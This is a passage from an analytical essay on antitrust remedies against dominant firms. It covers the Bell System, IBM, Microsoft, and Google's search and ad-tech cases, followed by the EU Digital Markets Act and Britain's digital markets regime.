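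In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) found that American telecommunications patenting rose by roughly a fifth after the break-up, and that companies unrelated to Bell drove the increase. But regulators had already opened much of the equipment market in the 1970s, and digital technology was changing the industry at the same time, so this case alone can't fully isolate the effect of the break-up. The two episodes are more persuasive together, because free patent licences didn't increase innovation in telephone equipment while Bell controlled the buyers, and innovation increased after it lost that control.

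The break-up of AT&T needed more supervision than break-ups should need in theory. The decree kept the regional companies out of long-distance service and manufacturing, and Judge Harold Greene spent over a decade ruling on requests to relax such limits before Congress replaced them in 1996. By the end of 2006, mergers had combined most of the regional companies into two firms, Verizon and a new AT&T.

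### IBM's long trial

The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969 for monopolizing general-purpose computers. That June, IBM announced that it would charge separately for software and services it had included with its machines. Independent programmers no longer had to compete with software that IBM supplied at no extra charge, and a market for packaged software grew.

The lawsuit probably contributed to IBM's decision, but it was not the only reason. IBM's software costs were rising, and the company had been considering the change before the department sued. Watts Humphrey, an IBM manager who worked on the change, later recalled that its lawyers considered the old practice hard to defend.

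The IBM trial opened in 1975 and was still going in January 1982, when William Baxter, the head of the Antitrust Division, dropped the case as "without merit." He announced the AT&T settlement on the same day. Five months earlier, IBM had launched its personal computer with an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system, and it let Microsoft sell that system to other manufacturers. Wu attributes some of IBM's restraint to antitrust pressure, but IBM was also in a hurry, and buying parts was faster than designing them.

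If Wu is right, the government's abandoned case against IBM helped create the modern software industry. Nobody can measure how much IBM held back because of the lawsuit, so it is weak evidence for bringing more such cases. It is better evidence of the burden they impose, since the Justice Department spent thirteen years on this one and obtained no order.

### The Microsoft decree

Judge Jackson ordered Microsoft in June 2000 to split into one company for Windows and another for its other software. The D.C. Circuit overturned the order a year later, partly because Jackson had not held a hearing on the remedy. The court also wanted clearer proof that the illegal conduct had kept Microsoft dominant. Under President George W. Bush, the Justice Department stopped seeking a break-up and settled in November 2001.

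The decree barred Microsoft from punishing PC makers that promoted rival software, and let them hide the icons of programs such as Internet Explorer. Microsoft also had to disclose the technical information other programs needed to work with Windows. It had to let makers of server software license the protocols Windows PCs used to communicate with Microsoft's servers. A committee of three experts helped check compliance.

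The server provision went beyond the conduct that the courts had condemned. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) recounts the trial judge's reasoning that servers could threaten Windows much as Netscape once had. An appeals court upheld the provision in 2004, although Microsoft's refusal to disclose the information it covered "played no role" in the finding against the company. The government now relies on that precedent to defend including AI products in the Google search remedy.

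Most of the decree was due to end in 2007, but Microsoft took so long to document the protocols properly that the court extended it until May 2011. Windows kept more than 90 percent of the PC market for nearly all of that time. The decree failed if its aim was to open the market for PC operating systems, but it may have stopped Microsoft from extending its power to the web.

### Whether the case made room for Google

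Wu and others argue that Microsoft could have crushed Google if it had been free of legal trouble. In the early 2000s, Microsoft controlled the browser most people used to reach Google's site, and could have blocked the site, slowed it down or repeatedly steered people elsewhere. Bill Gates has said that the case distracted Microsoft, and that it would otherwise have won the phone market that Google's Android took. His account supports Wu's argument, but it is also a flattering excuse for losing that market.

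However, Microsoft did steer people toward its own search service. Internet Explorer sent searches from its address bar to MSN Search by default, but Google still grew. Microsoft's slow start in search can be explained without antitrust law, since the company did not finish its own search technology until about 2005, when Google was already the leader.

The decree helped Google in one documented instance. In 2007 Google complained that Windows Vista made it hard to use other companies' programs for searching the files on a PC, and Microsoft agreed to change Vista. The product was minor, but the episode shows that Google could use the decree to get Microsoft to change Windows. Whether the case protected Google more broadly depends on what Microsoft's executives would have done without it, and the record doesn't settle that.

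### Enforcement and growth across the economy

*Antitrust Enforcement Increases Economic Activity* (Babina, Barkai and colleagues, 2023) covers all 3,055 antitrust suits that the Justice Department brought from 1971 to 2018. For industries that mainly serve local customers, the researchers compared states where the department had sued with the same industry in other states. Employment rose by 5.4 percent in the targeted industries and the number of businesses by 4.1 percent, and both gains lasted.

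Sales rose less than employment, which suggests that the firms produced more and charged less. Economists expect this when a cartel ends, because cartels limit output to keep prices high. The main weakness of this evidence is that officials may have sued where an industry was about to grow anyway, for instance because a building boom produced more contracts to rig and more complaints. Targeted and untargeted states had followed similar paths before the suits, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

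This is good evidence that some enforcement works, but not that breaking up Google would work, because most of the department's suits concerned price-fixing and bid-rigging. The method also needs states unaffected by the lawsuit for comparison, and no American state has a separate market for search engines.

In *How European Markets Became Free*, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2018) argue that European markets were less competitive than American ones until the 1990s but later became more so, with lower concentration and lower excess profits. They explain the shift by arguing that countries sharing a regulator make it more independent than their own agencies had been, because each fears that another member will capture it. In support, they find that countries with weaker institutions gained more from handing enforcement to the EU.

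Studies that group subsidiaries under their parent companies show concentration rising in Europe too, as described earlier. A comparison of two economies also can't separate the effects of antitrust policy from those of the EU's single market, which removed trade barriers in the same period. Stricter policy may have lowered the price of French phone service, but it did not produce a European rival to Google. The EU fined Google more than €8 billion between 2017 and 2019, although a court later annulled one fine and reduced another, and Google still has about 90 percent of the search market there.

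### The search remedy

Judge Mehta announced his remedy for Google's search monopoly on September 2, 2025. He set its term at six years, after the plaintiffs had asked for up to ten and Google for three.

| Proposal | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| End exclusive contracts | Ordered, and extended to Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app | They closed the market to rivals |
| Sell Chrome | Refused | Too little proof that illegal conduct kept Google dominant |
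| Sell Android later if competition does not increase | Refused | No evidence that a sale was feasible or would help |
| Stop paying for placement | Refused for now | Risk to phone makers, browsers and their customers |
| Share search data | Ordered in a narrower form | The contracts gave Google data that rivals could not get |
| Supply search results and ads to rivals | Ordered for five years | Rivals need time to build their own |
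| Show users a choice of search engines | Refused | Courts should avoid designing products, and the benefit was unproven |

Google can still pay Apple to be the default search engine, but it can't make the payment depend on keeping that position for more than a year. Its partners must also be free to offer rival search engines and AI products. Qualified competitors get a one-time copy of part of Google's web index and some data on what people search for and click on, but not its advertising data.

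Mehta thought ending the contracts alone would change little, because Google had used the extra searches to improve its results and attract more users. He cited a 2025 ruling in Epic's case over Android apps, in which another appeals court used similar reasoning to uphold an order that Google open its app catalog to competing stores. The search experiment described earlier suggests the data would help Bing only slightly, though a small newcomer could gain more.

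AI companies can also qualify to receive data. No witness at the first trial described AI assistants as a near-term threat to search, but AI assistants were the main subject of the second trial. The December 2025 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia covers AI products if answering a wide range of questions is one of their principal functions. To receive data, a company must meet security standards, have a plan to compete, and requalify every year. Mehta expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to meet these requirements easily.

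### Why Mehta refused to order a sale of Chrome

Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome, even though its default setting accounts for about 20 percent of American searches. He found that Google had also stayed dominant through lawful means, such as having the best search engine, and he could not attribute enough of its position to the illegal contracts to justify a sale. He also found that the plaintiffs had not shown that milder remedies would fail, and that Chrome's default was not one of the illegal restraints. He also noted that more than 80 percent of Chrome's users are outside the United States, while the case concerned only the American market. Chrome depends on Google's systems for security, storage and account sign-in, and he doubted that a buyer could replace them without making the browser worse.

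According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the plaintiffs answered that a sale would open an important channel to rivals and stop Google from favoring its own search engine there. Their economist, Tasneem Chipty, estimated that it would shift 7 percent of the market to rivals. That is a modest gain for such a disruptive remedy, which makes Mehta's refusal to order it easier to defend.

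Mehta's causation rule, however, lets a monopolist benefit from uncertainty it created. The lenient test for liability in the Microsoft case makes the monopolist bear that uncertainty, but the rule requires stronger proof for a break-up. Mehta found a stronger causal link than the one in the Microsoft case, yet it still wasn't enough to justify a break-up. A plaintiff would rarely have better evidence about a product that many people also like.

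### The appeals over payments

Neither the Justice Department nor the states are appealing Judge Amit Mehta's refusal to make Google sell Chrome. They want a ban on Google's payments for search placement. Mehta accepted that a ban could bring "a much-needed thaw" and might lead Apple to enter the market. The plaintiffs' economist, Tasneem Chipty, had predicted that 31 percent of the market could move to rivals, but Mehta found that figure too speculative.

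Mehta refused to ban Google's payments for default placement mainly because of the effect on other companies. If Apple kept Google as the default without payment, as its executives suggested it would, Google would save billions of dollars and rivals would gain nothing. A browser maker that switched to a weaker search engine would probably earn less, and Mozilla said that losing Google's money could eventually put Firefox out of business. Mehta also cited the finding by Allcott and colleagues that making Bing the default everywhere would harm inattentive people who prefer Google. He hoped that heavily funded AI companies could now compete for placement.

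The government replies that Mehta applied the wrong test. It relies on a 1961 Supreme Court decision about du Pont's shares in General Motors, under which a court must first find a remedy that restores competition and may consider hardship to others only when choosing between remedies that would work. Mehta never found that his order would work without a payment ban. The government adds that the study he cited did not measure the long-run benefits of competition, and that his order leaves Apple with a reason to stay out of search, which he found harmful in 2024. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' warning that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with its past gains.

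The legal argument for the ban is strong, because Mehta offered little more than hope that the market would open. Whether the ban would work is less certain. If most distributors kept Google for free, Google's profits would rise at first, and any gain in competition would depend on whether Apple then built a search engine or backed a rival. One alternative is to let Google share revenue from searches without requiring default placement in return. Mehta declined to consider it because the plaintiffs had not proposed it and he had little evidence about it. He said he would reconsider payments if competition does not return.

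Google filed notice on January 16, 2026 that it was appealing against the whole judgment, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. It objects to sharing data and supplying search results, and argues that AI products lie outside the markets in the case. The government answers that Google itself proposed applying the ban on exclusive contracts to AI.

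The order took effect on February 3, 2026, but MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported in May that Google had not yet been required to provide any data. The technical committee still had to settle the license terms and privacy safeguards. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported that Google told Mehta in October that officials were demanding more than his order required. Because the judgment lasts only six years, long disputes over details favor Google even if it loses them.

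### The advertising remedy

In the advertising case, the plaintiffs asked Judge Brinkema to make Google sell its ad exchange, AdX, and separate its publisher ad server. She refused on September 2, 2026, and released her reasons two weeks later. Google's advertising technology business had revenue of $30 billion the year before, about 8 percent of its parent company's total.

She ordered these changes instead, according to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026) and Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*:

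- AdX must send real-time bids to rival ad servers, so a newspaper can leave Google's ad server without losing AdX's bids.
- AdX and Google's ad server must both work with Prebid, free software that lets publishers take bids from several exchanges at once.
- Google must share more auction data with publishers and competitors.
- AdWords, Google's most popular tool for advertisers, may not favor Google's own exchange and ad server when it bids.

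These terms address the illegal tie directly. If the new connections work as well as Google's own, the newspaper in the earlier example could switch ad servers without losing $200,000 a year, and a rival would only need to offer a better product to win its business.

TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reports that Brinkema called a sale "neither realistic nor needed." She thought that a sale would be very complex, that conduct rules could do the same job, and that courts do not normally break up companies for tying. The plaintiffs had no committed buyer. She also expected AI to disrupt the industry before a long separation finished, although she acknowledged that AI had changed advertising technology less than search.

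The plaintiffs' main reply was that Google could still manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect," according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Google says the exchange handles 55 million requests a second, or nearly five trillion a day. A monitor can test samples for bias, but a small tilt in Google's favor may look the same as an honest judgment that its advertising space is better. Montoya adds that Google had repeatedly found new ways to favor itself after dropping old ones. She also addresses the lack of a buyer, noting that interested companies had testified but could not commit before examining the business, which is normal in any large sale.

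Brinkema's skepticism about a sale has some basis in the case. Courts are most willing to order the sale of a business that a company acquired illegally, and she had already rejected the claim that Google's purchase of DoubleClick was anticompetitive. At closing arguments, a government lawyer conceded that no buyer had been identified, according to Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire*. A sale might also have had to wait until the appeals finished, while conduct rules can take effect sooner.

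Her forecast about AI is a less convincing reason for caution. A sale may be unnecessary if AI soon weakens Google's position, but if AI strengthens that position, the conduct rules will be too weak and publishers will be harmed. She also set the term at six years instead of the fifteen the plaintiffs wanted, and exempted DV360, a tool for large advertisers, from the data-sharing and connection rules.

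Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that both judges left Google with its "dangerous competitive weapons." ABC News reports that shares of Google's parent company had risen 45 percent since Mehta's decision. Much of that rise reflects optimism about AI, so it is only limited evidence that investors do not fear the remedy. Goswami (2026), in *Google avoids another breakup*, counts Meta's victory as a third refusal in a year to break up a large technology firm, but the judge in Meta's case found no violation and so had nothing to remedy. The Justice Department called the advertising order a victory and left open an appeal over the break-up, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

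### The EU's Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers," companies whose services connect very large numbers of businesses and consumers. A company normally qualifies if it has annual EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. The European Commission named Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft in 2023 and added Booking in 2024.

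Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has barred the first six companies it covers from ranking their own services above rivals' or stopping app developers from advertising cheaper offers elsewhere. It also requires them to let users change default settings easily. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide revenue, or 20 percent for repeated violations. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting developers and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and accepting the use of their personal data.

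The measured effects so far are mixed. The clearest gain for a small competitor is the one Akesson and colleagues estimated for Firefox, reported earlier. Google's share of search has barely moved. After Google changed its hotel results to comply with the rule against self-preferencing, it said free clicks to hotels' own booking pages had fallen by as much as 30 percent. Google opposes the rule, but a drop is plausible because comparison sites such as Booking gained space on the page. Such a rule can therefore help large intermediaries and hurt the businesses that pay them.

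A study that Apple commissioned in 2025 found that developers who paid it lower commissions in Europe had kept or raised their prices on more than 90 percent of products. The study covered only a few months, and lower commissions might lead to new apps before lower prices, but its findings don't support the idea that consumers benefit quickly. Apple has also delayed some features in Europe, blaming the DMA's requirement that those features work with other companies' products. European users go without them during the delay, whether it is technically necessary or meant to pressure regulators.

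The Commission extended these duties to AI in July 2026. Google must give rival AI assistants access to the Android features that Gemini uses, according to MediaPost's *Google Ordered By EU Commission To Share Anonymized Search Data* (2026). It must also share anonymized search data with other search engines and with AI chatbots that search the web. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that these companies will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost. Google had wanted to leave out more than 90 percent of unique queries. That would have removed much of the data's value, because Cliqz, the small German search engine, did worst on rare queries.

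Licensing starts in January 2027, so nobody can yet measure its effect. Companies that receive the data must pass outside audits to protect users' privacy. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, describes a complaint that nobody outside Google will check Google's figures for costs and filtering. Those figures affect the price and contents of the data, so Google could weaken the rule without openly breaking it. Telephone network regulators had the same difficulty with cost-based prices.

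In November 2025 the Commission also opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should fall under the DMA. Neither service had met the user thresholds, which suit consumer apps better than computing sold to businesses.

### Britain's regime

Under a law that took effect in January 2025, Britain's CMA can designate a company as having "strategic market status" if it finds that the company has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance. It then writes rules for that company, whereas the DMA applies largely the same list to every gatekeeper. A company can defend its conduct by showing that the benefits to users outweigh the harm to competition. This makes mistaken rules less likely but gives the company more grounds for dispute.

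The CMA designated Google in search in October 2025, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms later that month. The search designation covered the AI-written answers in Google's results but not the separate Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review. In July 2025, a CMA inquiry had recommended that the agency consider designating Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing. The regime is too new to show effects on market shares or prices.

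In January 2026 the CMA proposed that Google let publishers keep their articles out of its AI-written answers while still appearing in ordinary search results. The American plaintiffs had asked Mehta for similar protection, and he refused because it had no connection to Google's illegal contracts. A regulator that sets rules in advance needs no such connection, so it can respond to a new problem before a company has broken any law. But it lacks the evidence of harm that a trial would produce.
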